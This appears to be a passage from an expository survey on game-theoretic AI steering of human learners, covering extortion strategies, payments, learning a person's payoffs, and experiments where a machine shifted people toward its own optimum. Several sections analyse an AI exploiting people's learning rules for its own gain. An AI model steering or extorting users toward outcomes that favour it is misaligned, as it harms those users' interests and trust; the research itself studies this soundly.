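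In Press and Dyson's simulations with a factor of 5, all ten versions of the learner, which differed in how easily they could change each part of their strategy, reached full cooperation. So did a much larger number of other runs, but Press and Dyson did not prove that small improvements always lead the human to full cooperation. Learning also takes more patience than with tit for tat. Against a factor of 3, a human who alternates between stretches of cooperation and defection will find that cooperation looks better only if those stretches average at least 11 rounds.

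A human who understands the rule, and thinks the AI might change it, can refuse to cooperate. The human then loses 0.91 points a round and the AI loses 2.73, which may persuade the AI to accept a lower factor. If the AI can't change its rule, refusing only loses points for both.

Later work examined whether extortion would survive in an evolving population. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones. This is partly because two extortioners who meet each demand a surplus three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that evolution favours generous strategies instead. These results are less reassuring for people who face an AI, since the AI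 need not meet copies of itself. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion has significantly better prospects when the two players come from separate populations.

### Payments

An AI that can transfer money, or anything else the human values, can give the reward in the same round the human earns it. A no-regret learner then counts the reward when comparing its actions with the alternatives. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023), a mediator watches several learners play and pays them according to their actions. Each learner's regret includes the payments that other actions would have brought.

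Payments can help with the two technicians from D'Andrea's first example, who care only about matching each other. A steady AI couldn't move them from date labels to project labels. An AI could instead offer 2 points to any technician who uses project labels on a day when the other uses date labels, and nothing otherwise.

| Other technician | Date labels earn | Project labels earn |
|---|---|---|
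| date | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| project | 0 | 1 |

Project labels are now better by 1 point whatever the other technician does. If each technician's regret is at most 100 points over 10,000 days, each uses date labels on at most 100 days. The labels therefore differ on at most 200 days. The AI pays only on those days, so it pays at most 400 points, or 0.04 a day. It might even pay nothing. If both technicians are fictitious players who know about the offer and have used date labels for 100 days, each one's total for project labels catches up with the total for date labels about 100 days later. They then switch on the same day, so neither collects the 2 points.

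Payments can vanish here because matching on project is already an equilibrium. Once the technicians reach it, neither needs a reward to stay. Zhang, Farina and colleagues extend this to any pure Nash equilibrium, including those where a player is indifferent between staying and leaving. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a player who departs from the target gets no payment. A player who keeps to it gets

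- α if everyone else does too,
- 1 + α if someone else doesn't.

The 1 point covers anything the player could lose when others depart from the target, and the bonus α makes the target action strictly better. A larger bonus costs the mediator more in every round, while a smaller one lets players stray more often, and each time they do, the mediator must compensate the others. If each of the n players has regret of at most R(T), rescaled to allow for the payments, a bonus of about √(nR(T)/T) best balances the two. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that the average payment to each player is then at most 4√(nR(T)/T), and that the same bound applies to how far play is from the target.

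If R(T) is √T, this bound shrinks with the fourth root of T. For two players, it is 0.18 points a round over a million rounds and 0.06 over 100 million. In the technicians' game, payments shrink faster, with the square root of T, because the AI doesn't need to pay a bonus once the technicians match.

The total payment still has to grow with the length of the game. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove this using two players who prefer to stay at a poor equilibrium. In any round where the payments would make them leave it, they choose actions that together collect more than half a point, so a budget of B points runs out after at most 2B such rounds. The players then return to the poor equilibrium for good, and their regret is still small enough to count as no regret.

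If the AI wants an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, it has to keep paying the human. In the prisoner's dilemma, an AI that always defects can offer the human 1.1 points for every round in which they cooperate. The human then gets 1.1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, while the AI keeps 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 when the human cooperates. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, analyse a similar deal between software agents that learn on behalf of their users. They prove that when two users choose their payment policies in equilibrium, neither ends up worse off than without payments. The gains may still be very unequal, as in the prisoner's dilemma example, and outsiders can lose. In second-price auctions, bidders who pay each other may leave the seller with almost no revenue.

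*Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026) points out that earlier control theory generally ignored what incentive payments cost the leader. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtract that cost from the leader's payoff and allow payments to continue as long as they bring in more than they cost.

### Which learner each tool needs

The table gives long-run average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, with the AI's payoff first. The right-hand column assumes the human compares periods long enough to reveal the AI's reactions and finds the best way to play.

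| What the AI commits to | Human with no external regret | Human who compares long-run averages |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| Always defect, and pay 1.1 for cooperation | 3.9, 1.1 | 3.9, 1.1 |

Humans who use fictitious play or best-respond to the last round also belong in the middle column, because they hold the AI's moves fixed and never choose a dominated action. Tit for tat and extortion need a human who counts the AI's later responses as part of a move's payoff. Payments work with either kind of learner because the AI's own action stays the same and the reward depends only on the current round, so both comparisons favour cooperation. But if cooperation beats defection by only 0.1 points per round, a human whose regret reaches 100 points over 10,000 rounds could defect in 1,000 of them,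 which would lower the AI's average payoff from 3.9 to 3.61.

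## Leading when the human's payoffs are unknown or the human looks ahead

Every way of leading described so far, from steady mixtures to payments, requires the AI to know roughly what the human wants. An AI that doesn't know has to work it out from the human's behaviour. This may be impossible even when the human isn't hiding anything, and a human who looks ahead may have good reason to hide what they want.

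### Two people the AI cannot tell apart

Zhang and colleagues prove that an AI cannot learn to lead if all it knows is that the human is a no-regret learner. Their proof pairs the AI with one of two people, whom we can call Ruth and Max. In each round, the AI and the human both pick red or blue. (The proof allows a range of values where this table has 0.1.)

| AI, human | AI's payoff | Ruth's payoff | Max's payoff |
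|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red, blue | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| blue, red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| blue, blue | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Ruth does better with blue whatever the AI picks, so the AI can earn at most 0.1 a round with her, by always picking blue. Max wants to match the AI, so if it picks red slightly more than half the time, he picks red and the AI averages almost 0.5 a round.

If the AI always picks blue, Ruth and Max both pick blue. The AI can tell them apart only by picking red, and it earns 0.1 less in each red round if the human is Ruth. So an AI that does well with Ruth can pick red in only a small share of rounds. But as long as the AI picks red less than half the time, Max has no regret from always picking blue, because no other fixed choice would have matched more often. He can behave exactly like Ruth for the whole game, and the AI then averages about 0.1 with him instead of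 0.5.

To count as a no-regret learner, Max also has to do well against an AI that picks red most of the time. In the proof, he adds up what the AI would have lost by playing its red rounds with Ruth, and switches to an ordinary no-regret rule if the total passes a limit. He sets the limit above the losses this AI's testing would normally cause, but low enough that its share of the game shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. His rule therefore depends on the AI's algorithm, and for every algorithm that works with Ruth, some version of Max defeats it. An AI that knew his payoffs could still lead him, so the obstacle is learning them.

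Max gains by frustrating the AI, unlike the partner in Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility proof. He earns about 1 a round by behaving like Ruth, but would earn only about 0.5 if the AI led him.

### When the AI knows how the human learns

If the AI knows something about how the human learns, it can use how the human adjusts to find the mixtures at which the human's best response changes.

Zhang and colleagues first consider a human who, after each round, shifts towards whatever would have done better against the AI's latest mixture, and stops only when already best-responding. If the human has two actions, the AI can infer from the direction of each shift which action is better against that mixture. In the original lab, the technician prefers project labels once the AI uses them more than a third of the time. Suppose the AI first uses project labels with probability 1/2, and the technician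 shifts towards project. The AI then tries 1/4 (the technician shifts towards date), 3/8 (project), 5/16 (date) and 11/32 (project). After five tests, it knows that the threshold lies between 5/16 and 11/32. Ten tests would narrow the gap to about a thousandth. The AI then commits to a mixture slightly on the safe side of the threshold.

An AI with more than two actions can run such a search for each pair of them. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a similar approach works when the human has more than two actions.

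Their other method allows more human actions but requires the AI to know the human's exact learning rule, such as exponential weights or a related rule, including the learning rate. Suppose the human in Schipper's game multiplies a column's weight by 1.01 for every point the column would have earned. The odds of column b over column a rise by 1 per cent when the AI plays row b and fall by about the same amount when it plays row c. The AI can conclude that an equal mix of these two rows would leave the human indifferent. If the human's adjustments are noisy, the AI repeats each row many times and averages the results.

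If the human's regret grows like √T, either method can keep the AI's total shortfall from its Stackelberg value V to the order of T^(3/4). The rate is the same for an AI that knows the human's payoffs from the start, so in a long game the AI loses little by not knowing them at first.

Both methods assume that the AI sees the human's choice probabilities, but with a real person it would see only the choices. Detecting a shift from 50 to 51 per cent would take thousands of choices, and the person would keep learning in the meantime.

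### How many rounds the tests take

Brown and colleagues give the AI less information about the learning rule. Their AI tests a mixture by playing it until the human settles on a reply. Procedures from earlier research can find a nearly optimal commitment with only a moderate number of such tests, if each reply the human might give is the best reply to a reasonably large share of the AI's possible mixtures.

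Each test can take a long time, depending on how the human learns. Brown and colleagues prove that the AI can always learn to lead if the human's regret per round is low at every point in the game once enough rounds have passed, not just at the end. Max can violate this condition. If the AI opened with 1,000 rounds of red and he kept picking blue, his regret after 1,000 rounds would be 1,000, but he could still have low regret per round by the end of a million rounds. Even under this condition, each test may have to outweigh everything the AI did before, so the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of tests.

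They construct a game where this happens with a mean-based learner. For each of the AI's M actions, the human has a specific reply with payoff 1 against that action and 0 against the others. For each pair of AI actions, the human also has a "safety" action with payoff 2/3 against either of them. A human who goes by total past payoffs won't switch to the specific reply until the AI has played the new action more than twice as often as any other. Each test must therefore last more than twice as long as any earlier one. If the first test takes one round, testing 20 actions takes more than a million rounds.

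In the same game, the AI can learn to lead a no-swap-regret human in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with M. During a test, the human gets 1/3 of a point less per round from a safety action that covers the AI's new action than from the specific reply. Earlier gains from that safety action can offset the loss, but only for a limited time.

An AI can also quickly test someone who has low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of play, because only recent rounds affect their choices. Forgetting older rounds protected people against the plan of playing Top first and then Bottom, but here it makes their preferences easier to discover.

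For a similar reason, the AI can learn a human's best responses from their play when the human forecasts the AI's moves. Suppose the human's forecasts are calibrated over every long enough stretch, as Haghtalab and colleagues assume. If the AI plays the same mixed strategy throughout such a stretch, each reply the human plays often is nearly a best response to that strategy. The AI can then earn V in the limit by waiting for the human to partly converge, as Donahue and colleagues note.

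| What the AI knows about the human | Can it learn to lead? |
|---|---|
| No external regret by the end of the game | Not with every such human |
| No external regret at every point in the game | Yes, but it may take exponentially many rounds |
| Low regret over every long stretch | Yes, in polynomially many rounds |
| No swap regret | In polynomially many rounds in the game with safety actions |
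| Calibrated over every long stretch | Yes, in the limit |
| The exact rule, such as exponential weights | Yes, with a total shortfall of order T^(3/4) if regret is of order √T |

### When both sides are still learning what they want

People often don't know their own payoffs either. In the model by Donahue and colleagues, each side sees only a noisy version of its own payoff. The leader acts first in each round, as a recommender system does, and the follower sees the leader's action before responding. These are the average payoffs in the two nearly identical games described earlier, with 0.001 as the tiny payoff.

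| Leader, follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| a1, b2 | 0.2 | 0 in game X, 0.002 in game Y |
| a2, b1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| a2, b2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In game X, the follower answers a1 with b1, so the leader chooses a1 and earns 0.6. In game Y, the follower would answer a1 with b2, leaving the leader with only 0.2, so the leader chooses a2 and the follower earns 0.6.

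Because the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the follower would have to try a1 with b2 about 250,000 times before the typical error in their average was as small as the 0.002 difference between the games. Until the players can tell the games apart, they have to play the same way in both. Suppose they play a1 and b1 in a share p of rounds, and a2 and b1 in the rest. The leader falls short of its Stackelberg payoff by 0.1(1 − p) in game X, and the follower by about 0.6p in game Y. The best compromise is p = 1/7, where each shortfall is about 0.086 points a round. A single planner who chose both actions and saw both payoffs would face the same problem. More rounds don't solve it, because the difference between X and Y can be smaller in a longer game.

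Donahue and colleagues therefore propose a more tolerant benchmark. Let W(ε) be the most the leader can guarantee itself if the follower may choose any reply within ε of their best. The leader's benchmark is

the minimum over ε ≤ γ of W(ε) + ε,

where γ is the largest error that the benchmark allows for. The added ε keeps the benchmark from falling too far when it allows for larger errors. The follower's benchmark works similarly. It takes the follower's best payoff against the worst action the leader might reasonably choose, given errors of up to ε, and adds ε.

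In both example games, the leader's tolerant benchmark is about 0.5 and the follower's is at most 0.003. The pair can meet both benchmarks by always playing a2 and b1. But the follower's benchmark in game Y has fallen from 0.6 to almost nothing, so a user could meet it and still get almost none of what the Stackelberg equilibrium would have given them.

With suitable algorithms, each side's total shortfall from these benchmarks over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), and no pair of algorithms can improve on that rate in general. A single learner facing fixed average payoffs can keep its shortfall to about √T. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, although the actual shortfalls also depend on the number of actions.

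In the simplest method that achieves the slower rate, each side tries its actions for about E rounds and then commits to the one that looks best. The trials can lose up to about E points. The estimates are then off by about 1/√E, which can lose another T/√E points over the game. The two losses balance when E is about T^(2/3). Donahue and colleagues show that a rate of √T is possible under a weaker benchmark, or if the two sides agree on which outcomes differ substantially.

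### Why the leader should wait

The method works only if the leader runs its trials after the follower has finished theirs. Donahue and colleagues use this game to show what can go wrong, with the leader's payoff listed first.

| | Follower: b1 | Follower: b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: a1** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| **Leader: a2** | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

The follower does better with b1 against either action. Once the follower knows this, a1 is best for both sides. But while the follower is still trying both replies equally often, a1 earns the leader 0.4 on average and a2 earns it 0.45. A leader that decides then commits to a2, and both sides earn 0.1 less in every later round than they would with a1. If the leader instead discards its early results and starts again once the follower has settled, it averages 0.6 with a1 and 0.5 with a2, and picks a1.

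In a more flexible version, the leader keeps adjusting after the waiting period. The follower can use any rule whose replies to an action reliably improve as the leader repeats that action. The leader doesn't need to see the replies. An AI that tests different ways of leading a new user should similarly give little weight to the first sessions, when the user is still experimenting.

### A human who looks ahead

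The humans considered so far have been myopic. A human who expects the AI to learn from their replies may choose those replies to mislead it.

Suppose the AI in Schipper's game knows its own payoffs but not the human's. It plays row c to see how the human responds. The human gets 7 points from column a and 6 from column b, so a myopic human picks a. The AI then works out its half-and-half mixture, which gives the human 9.5 points a round. A human who looks ahead could reply with column b every time. The AI would conclude that they always prefer column b and settle for row b, which gives the human 13 points a round. The human loses 1 point with each false reply, but then gets 3.5 points a round more than they would under the mixture. If the AI tests row c for 100 rounds, the human makes up the loss within 29 rounds of the AI switching to row b.

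Watching more closely doesn't help the AI, because someone who really did prefer column b would reply in the same way. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) cites several papers on followers who deceive leaders like this. It also describes work by Kolumbus and Nisan on players who must use no-regret algorithms but can misrepresent their private information. In several classes of games, some equilibria involve misreporting. When the human and the AI have the same interests, as in the original lab, a technician who pretended to prefer date labels would only hurt themselves.

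The AI can make deception less attractive by reacting late, if the human cares less about the future than the present. As Zhang and colleagues note, Haghtalab, Lykouris and others extended the theory of learning to lead to such people in 2022. Suppose the human values each round 10 per cent less than the one before, and the AI waits D rounds before it reacts to a reply. Even if one false reply fooled the AI for good, it would be worth at most

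3.5 × (0.9^D + 0.9^(D+1) + …) = 35 × 0.9^D

points to the human. If the AI reacts in the next round, that is 31.5 points. If it waits 34 rounds, it is less than the 1 point that the false reply costs, so the human does better to reply honestly. For someone who discounts by only 1 per cent a round, the AI would have to wait 583 rounds. If the human doesn't discount at all and the game is long enough, no fixed delay will do.

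A human who is nearly indifferent also loses less by replying falsely. If the AI tests a mixture that plays row b 49 per cent of the time, a false reply loses the human only 0.02 points, and the AI would have to wait 71 rounds instead of 34. An AI searching for the exact threshold runs many such tests, so its method has to tolerate some wrong answers.

### Whether the uninformed side can catch up

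Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study two players who both plan ahead. The payoff tables are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. One player learns the result, while the other gets only an unreliable hint. For example, the hint might be right half the time and a random draw otherwise. Each player then chooses an algorithm for the whole repeated game. The researchers study what the players earn when each algorithm is a best response to the other.

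There is always an equilibrium of this kind in which the informed player earns its Stackelberg value. But for some distributions, no pure equilibrium gives the uninformed player its own Stackelberg value on average. So if a strategic human knows the payoffs and the AI doesn't, the AI may be unable to earn what it could have with full knowledge.

The uninformed player may still learn the payoffs eventually, but using that knowledge can change the other player's incentives. If the AI in Schipper's game always exploited an honest reply, the human would have a reason not to give one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues argue that earlier positive results depended on at least one player not choosing its algorithm strategically.

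The advantage of better information can disappear if neither player knows the payoffs for certain. In some of these cases, the player with the less reliable hint reaches its Stackelberg value and the better-informed player does not, because the less-informed player can work out the true payoffs faster. These results also describe equilibria, but a real person may never have thought about which learning rule is the best reply to the AI's.

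### Why a reliable learner invites teaching

A person who can choose how to learn might look for a rule that works well in every game and that the other player would also want to use. Schipper proves that no rule can have all three of the following properties:

- It is uncoupled, meaning that it doesn't use the other player's payoffs.
- If both players use it, play eventually settles on a Nash equilibrium in every game that has a pure one.
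- If one player uses it, the other can't earn a higher long-run payoff, averaged over all games, by using a different rule.

The proof compares the game above, u2, with a game u1 that differs only in the AI's payoffs from row c, which are 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9. In u1, row c is always better for the AI, and the only equilibrium is row c with column a. Two players who use a rule with the first two properties must end up there. The human's payoffs are the same in both games, and their rule doesn't depend on the AI's payoffs. So if the AI plays u2 exactly as it would have played u1, the human responds as they would in u1, and play settles on row c with column a. The AI then gets 15, instead of the 13 it would have got by applying the rule to its true payoffs. Small changes to the payoffs don't affect the argument, so such games make up a positive share of all games.

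Schipper describes a learning rule, from Hart and Mas-Colell, that makes teaching especially easy. A player repeats their action if neither player changed actions between the last two rounds and their own action was a best response. Otherwise they choose at random. If the AI always plays row c, the human chooses at random until they pick column a twice in a row, which takes six rounds on average. They then stay with column a for good.

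The theorem still holds if the rules only have to reach correlated equilibria, or if the games have only two actions per player. Schipper also proves that the AI can teach without knowing the human's payoffs if the human's rule uses only a fixed number of recent rounds and doesn't change over time. The AI acts for a while as if it had each possible pattern of preferences in turn, sees where play settles, and then sticks with the pattern that gave it the highest payoff. With two actions per player, there are only four patterns to try, ignoring ties. This result doesn't contradict the one about Ruth and Max, because Max doesn't have to settle on an equilibrium and he keeps track of the whole game.

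A rule can still have all three properties if players use it only in common-interest games, where one outcome is best for both, such as the original lab and the stag hunt. The same is true of games that players can solve by discarding their weakly dominated actions once, such as the prisoner's dilemma. But a person who sees only their own payoffs can't tell whether the other player shares their favourite outcome. A person who knows both payoff tables can instead calculate an equilibrium and play it whatever the AI does. In u2 they would always choose column b, and the AI could not teach them anything.

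### When both sides try to lead

Schipper's theorem shows why a player would rather teach a learner than learn alongside one, but if both players reason this way, neither will be the learner.

Brown and colleagues' result on pairs of no-swap-regret learners helps show where this is likely. Such a pair can be stable only if some correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values at once. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, and so does the stag hunt if the pair settles on stag. In the battle of the sexes, each player's Stackelberg value is 2, but a match gives the two players only 3 in total, so at least one would get more by leading. In Schipper's game, the AI would get more by leading, because its Stackelberg value is 15.5 and the only correlated equilibrium gives it 13.

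Two leaders do well in the stag hunt, since both hunt stag from the first round. In the battle of the sexes, the AI insists on project labels and the technician on date labels, and each gets 0 a day instead of the 1 they would get by following. Each wants to lead only if the other follows, so choosing whether to lead or follow creates the same conflict as choosing a label. Adding a rule for making that choice would create the same conflict over the rule, and Schipper warns that this leads to an infinite regress.

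Who gives in may depend on how much each side loses in a standoff. Suppose the AI in Schipper's game insists on row c and the human insists on column b. The AI gets 9 points a round, 4 fewer than if it gave in, and the human gets 6, 1 fewer than if they gave in. Compared with giving in themselves, the human gets 6 more points a round if the AI gives in, while the AI gets only 2 more if the human does. The human therefore has less to lose by holding out and more to gain.

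The AI is in an even weaker position if it uses its half-and-half mixture, because the human then loses nothing by refusing to play column a. If the AI plays row b 49 per cent of the time, the human still loses only 0.02 points a round by refusing. So a strategic human loses least by refusing to play column a against the mixtures that earn the AI most from a myopic learner.

A human gains from holding out only if the AI adapts to them individually. Schipper cites an argument by Fudenberg and Levine that in a large anonymous population, each player has almost no incentive to change how others will play. Similarly, when replies from millions of users train a shared model, one user can do little to change what it learns, but the model can still teach all of them.

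## Experiments with people

Three experiments by Chasnov and colleagues help show whether people judge their actions against a machine's current move or by the outcome after it reacts. In one, a hidden machine steered people who were trying to shrink a bar on a screen. The statistics below come from the 2023 preprint. Chasnov and colleagues published a journal version in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

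### The game behind the bar

Each experiment used 20 new people, recruited online. A person moved a cursor left or right to choose an action h between −1 and 1, while the machine chose an action m. The height of the bar showed the person's cost. Behind the screen, the costs were

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125 for the person, and
c_M = ½m² + h² − hm for the machine.

If m stays fixed, the person does best at h = m/3 − 2/15. If h stays fixed, the machine does best by copying it. The Nash equilibrium is the point where both hold. The researchers chose the numbers so that each outcome of interest would lie at a different point. Putting those points into the formulas gives these costs, where lower is better:

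| Outcome | h, m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led outcome | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| AI-led outcome (not tested) | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |

In a consistent-conjectures equilibrium, each player has a belief about how the other's action changes when their own does. Each plays optimally given that belief, and both beliefs are correct.

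### When the machine adapts faster

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved its action a fraction α of the way towards the person's action. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of α, in random order. At α = 0, the machine stayed at its Nash action. At α = 0.003, it took about four seconds to close half the gap if the person's action stayed still, and at α = 1 it copied the person's action almost instantly.

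As α rose, play moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led outcome. People's average action did not differ significantly from the Nash prediction at α = 0 (P = 0.20) or from the human-led prediction at α = 1 (P = 0.49). P is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the prediction were exactly right, and the researchers counted 0.05 or less as significant. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a prediction is right, but the gaps were also small. The test statistics imply averages of about −0.18 at α = 0 and 0.19 at α = 1, against predictions of −0.2 and 0.2.

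The result at α = 1 shows that people judged their actions by the cost after the machine responded. If the machine had stayed at 0.2, a person could have lowered their cost from 0.080 to 0.044 by moving the cursor to about −0.07. Someone who assumed the machine would stay there would have made that move. People stayed near 0.2 because the machine moved with them and the bar grew. As Chasnov and colleagues point out, if people had adjusted by small steps while treating the machine's action as fixed, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where play could settle.

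To do this, people only had to search for the position with the lowest bar, because at α = 1 the bar's height already included the machine's reaction. When both players are people, neither reacts that fast. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people playing a movement version of the prisoner's dilemma mostly reached Nash solutions. Individuals who played both roles, using both hands, found cooperative solutions.

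### When the machine models the person

In the second experiment, the machine began by copying the cursor, then tried to learn how people respond to it. Trials came in pairs. In one trial of each pair, the machine added a small constant to its action. It then estimated

L = (change in the person's action) / (change in the machine's action).

A person who minimises their cost against the copying rule has L = −0.2, so they move left when the machine shifts right. Against a machine that holds its action fixed, the same person would have L = +1/3. The sign changes because the copying rule makes the machine move when the person moves the cursor.

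Given L, the machine's own cost is lowest when

m = h(1 − 2L)/(1 − L).

With L = −0.2, the machine should move 1.17 units for each unit the person moves. But this rule changes how people respond, so the machine has to estimate L again. The theory predicts that repeated updates will bring L to about −0.54 and the machine's slope to about 1.35, their values at the consistent-conjectures equilibrium.

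After ten pairs of trials, neither the people's slope nor the machine's differed significantly from these predictions, but the actions of both still did (P = 0.02). Judging from the test statistics, the people's actions had moved about two thirds of the way from the human-led outcome to the predicted point, and the machine's about three quarters. Chasnov and colleagues therefore count the shift as significant for the rules of response but not for the actions.

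The shift helped people but hurt the machine, whose cost at the predicted point is more than double its cost when it copied the cursor. The machine had estimated people's responses well, but it chose its next rule as if those responses were fixed, even though its rule produced them.

### When the machine adjusts its rule

The machine in the third experiment avoided this mistake without modelling people. In each pair of trials, it compared its costs under two rules of the form m = Lh, where L is now the machine's slope.

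The theory predicts that L will fall from 1 to 5/11. To see why, suppose both players are at 0, the machine's optimum. If the person moves the cursor slightly to the right, their cost rises by 2/15 of the distance. The machine then moves right too, which lowers the person's cost by 22/75 of the distance the machine moves. With a slope of 5/11, the two effects cancel, so the person gains nothing by moving and stays at 0.

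By the last pair of trials, people's actions had moved about four fifths of the way from the human-led outcome to the machine's optimum. The remaining gap was not significant for people's actions (P = 0.07), the machine's actions (P = 0.06) or the machine's cost (P = 0.07), but the slopes still differed significantly from the prediction (P = 0.01 for both players).

The statistics for the third experiment don't match its 20 participants. The preprint gives a t-statistic and an effect size, d, for each test, and t divided by d should be roughly the square root of the number of people. In this experiment the ratio is 3, which fits about 10 people, and so do the P-values. With 20 people, a t of 2.1 would be almost exactly at the threshold for significance. (In the first experiment the ratio fits 40 observations, presumably two trials per person, but the effects there are too large for this to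 matter.) The machine clearly moved people most of the way to its optimum, but the test is too weak to show that they reached it.

People's cost at the machine's optimum is 20 per cent higher than when they lead, but a third lower than in the Nash equilibrium. It is also lower than when the machine leads by committing to a single action. As in Schipper's game, both sides can do better when one follows a rule for responding to the other than when it commits to a fixed action.

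Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment with a different starting slope and with nine different positions for the machine's optimum, and repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic costs. Play shifted in the predicted direction each time, so the steering didn't depend on one particular choice of numbers.

### What the person can see

If people lead a fast machine because the bar includes its reaction, a display that leaves the reaction out should make them lead less. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested two displays on four groups of 30 people, also recruited online. Three groups saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. The fourth saw a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, each shaded to show what their cost would be at that spot if the AI kept its current action. The dots therefore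 showed the comparison used to calculate external regret.

When both players moved in two dimensions, the person's cursor was at −0.25 in each direction at the Nash equilibrium and at 0.25 in the human-led outcome. With the circle, people ended near the Nash point when the AI adapted slowly (α = 0.001), near 0 at α = 0.01, and near the human-led point at α = 0.1. With the dots, they followed the same trend but generally stayed closer to the Nash point. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the dots when the AI adapted slowly, because the dots then predicted the result of a move fairly well, and on their actual cost when it adapted quickly.

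The theory would lead us to expect this, but the evidence is weaker than for the first experiment. The paper reports medians and distributions without test statistics or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the difference between displays was. The displays also ran at different speeds, with 60 samples a second for the circle and 24 for the dots. If the AI updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, it adapted two and a half times more slowly for the people who saw dots, which alone would have moved them towards Nash.

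In the circle group, the AI's cost was lowest, and close to zero, at the middle speed, α = 0.01. The AI's optimum in this game lies halfway between the Nash and human-led points, so the middle speed happened to take people there. An AI that tried several speeds and kept the one with the lowest cost could have steered people without a model of them.

### Finding out what the person wants

The same kind of probing can serve the person's goals. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tasked the machine with minimising the person's cost when it could observe only the actions, not the cost itself. The cost was ½h² + ½m², so both players should end at 0.

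Suppose the machine holds its action at 0.6. The person moves the cursor to 0, which reveals their best action but not where they want the machine. The machine then changes its rule to m = h + 0.6, so that it moves with the cursor. The person can now pull it towards 0 by moving left, and their cost is lowest at h = −0.3, which brings the machine to 0.3. The machine takes 0.3 as its new estimate and repeats the procedure. In theory the error halves each time and is below 0.001 after ten repetitions.

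With 80 people in the one-dimensional game and 20 in each of three harder versions, the machine's estimates consistently approached the true optimum, much as in simulations. But the participants were a selected group of learners, because passing the attention checks required getting the cursor close to the best position, and those who failed five times had to leave. Isa and colleagues also call the prescribed cost a key limitation, because in the applications they have in mind, such as a powered exoskeleton, nobody tells the wearer what to minimise.

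Learning about a person can be quick when the task is physical and feedback is continuous. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, 20 people worked with a robot that estimated their cost functions from their movements. The estimates for a representative participant settled in about 20 seconds. The theorems in which learning to lead takes exponentially many rounds concern the worst case among many possible people and games, so they are consistent with this result.

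### How much regret people have

A bar that updates 60 times a second makes the better action easy to find. It is harder to find in an auction, but auctions offer a direct check on whether people are no-regret learners. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) assigned the values themselves, whereas the analysts of Bing's auctions had to infer what a click was worth.

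In one experiment, 120 people competed in groups of five. The members of each group bid against each other for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the bidder. Half the groups used an auction in which bidding one's true value is always best, and the other half used the type common in practice. In each half, some groups knew their values and others had to work them out from their earnings.

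Regret fell as people gained experience, most quickly at the start. Over the last 750 auctions, bidders in the four conditions earned on average 10 to 20 per cent less than the best fixed bid would have. Bidders with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent, while those with the lowest lost more than half. The gap is smaller in coins, because low-value bidders mostly win positions that get few clicks. Since the researchers assigned the values at random, the difference can't come from the bidders' education or ability. Nisan and Noti think low-value bidders were frustrated by losing and kept trying to win auctions they should have lost.

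These people learned, but they changed their bids more often as the session went on, even when they knew their value and bidding it was always best. In the common type of auction, a bidder who times their bids well can earn more than any fixed bid would, but none of the 60 bidders did. This is weaker evidence of myopia than it may seem, because someone who gave up coins to change how others bid would also show regret, as the cooperator facing tit for tat does.

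Regret is lower in simpler games. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) analysed 108 sessions from an earlier experiment by Selten and Chmura, in which people played two-by-two games for 200 rounds. In one session, the row players could have earned 9.32 a round by always choosing Down. They chose Up 11 per cent of the time and earned 8.99, so their regret was about 3.5 per cent.

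The researchers then hid one payoff at a time and tried to recover it from how people had played. Assuming a Nash equilibrium gave a typical error of 3.41 points, and assuming people had minimised their regret gave 3.25. The error fell to 2.29 when they assumed only that people were less likely to play in ways that caused more regret. The same assumption also worked best on the auction data, so people seem to make large mistakes less often than small ones.

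An AI that leads with a steady strategy needs to allow for this. If the AI in Schipper's game always plays row c, the human gets 7 points for column a and 6 for column b.

| Human's regret, as a share of 7 points | How often they choose column b | AI's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 15 |
| 3.5% | About 25% of rounds | 13.5 |
| 10% | 70% of rounds | 10.8 |

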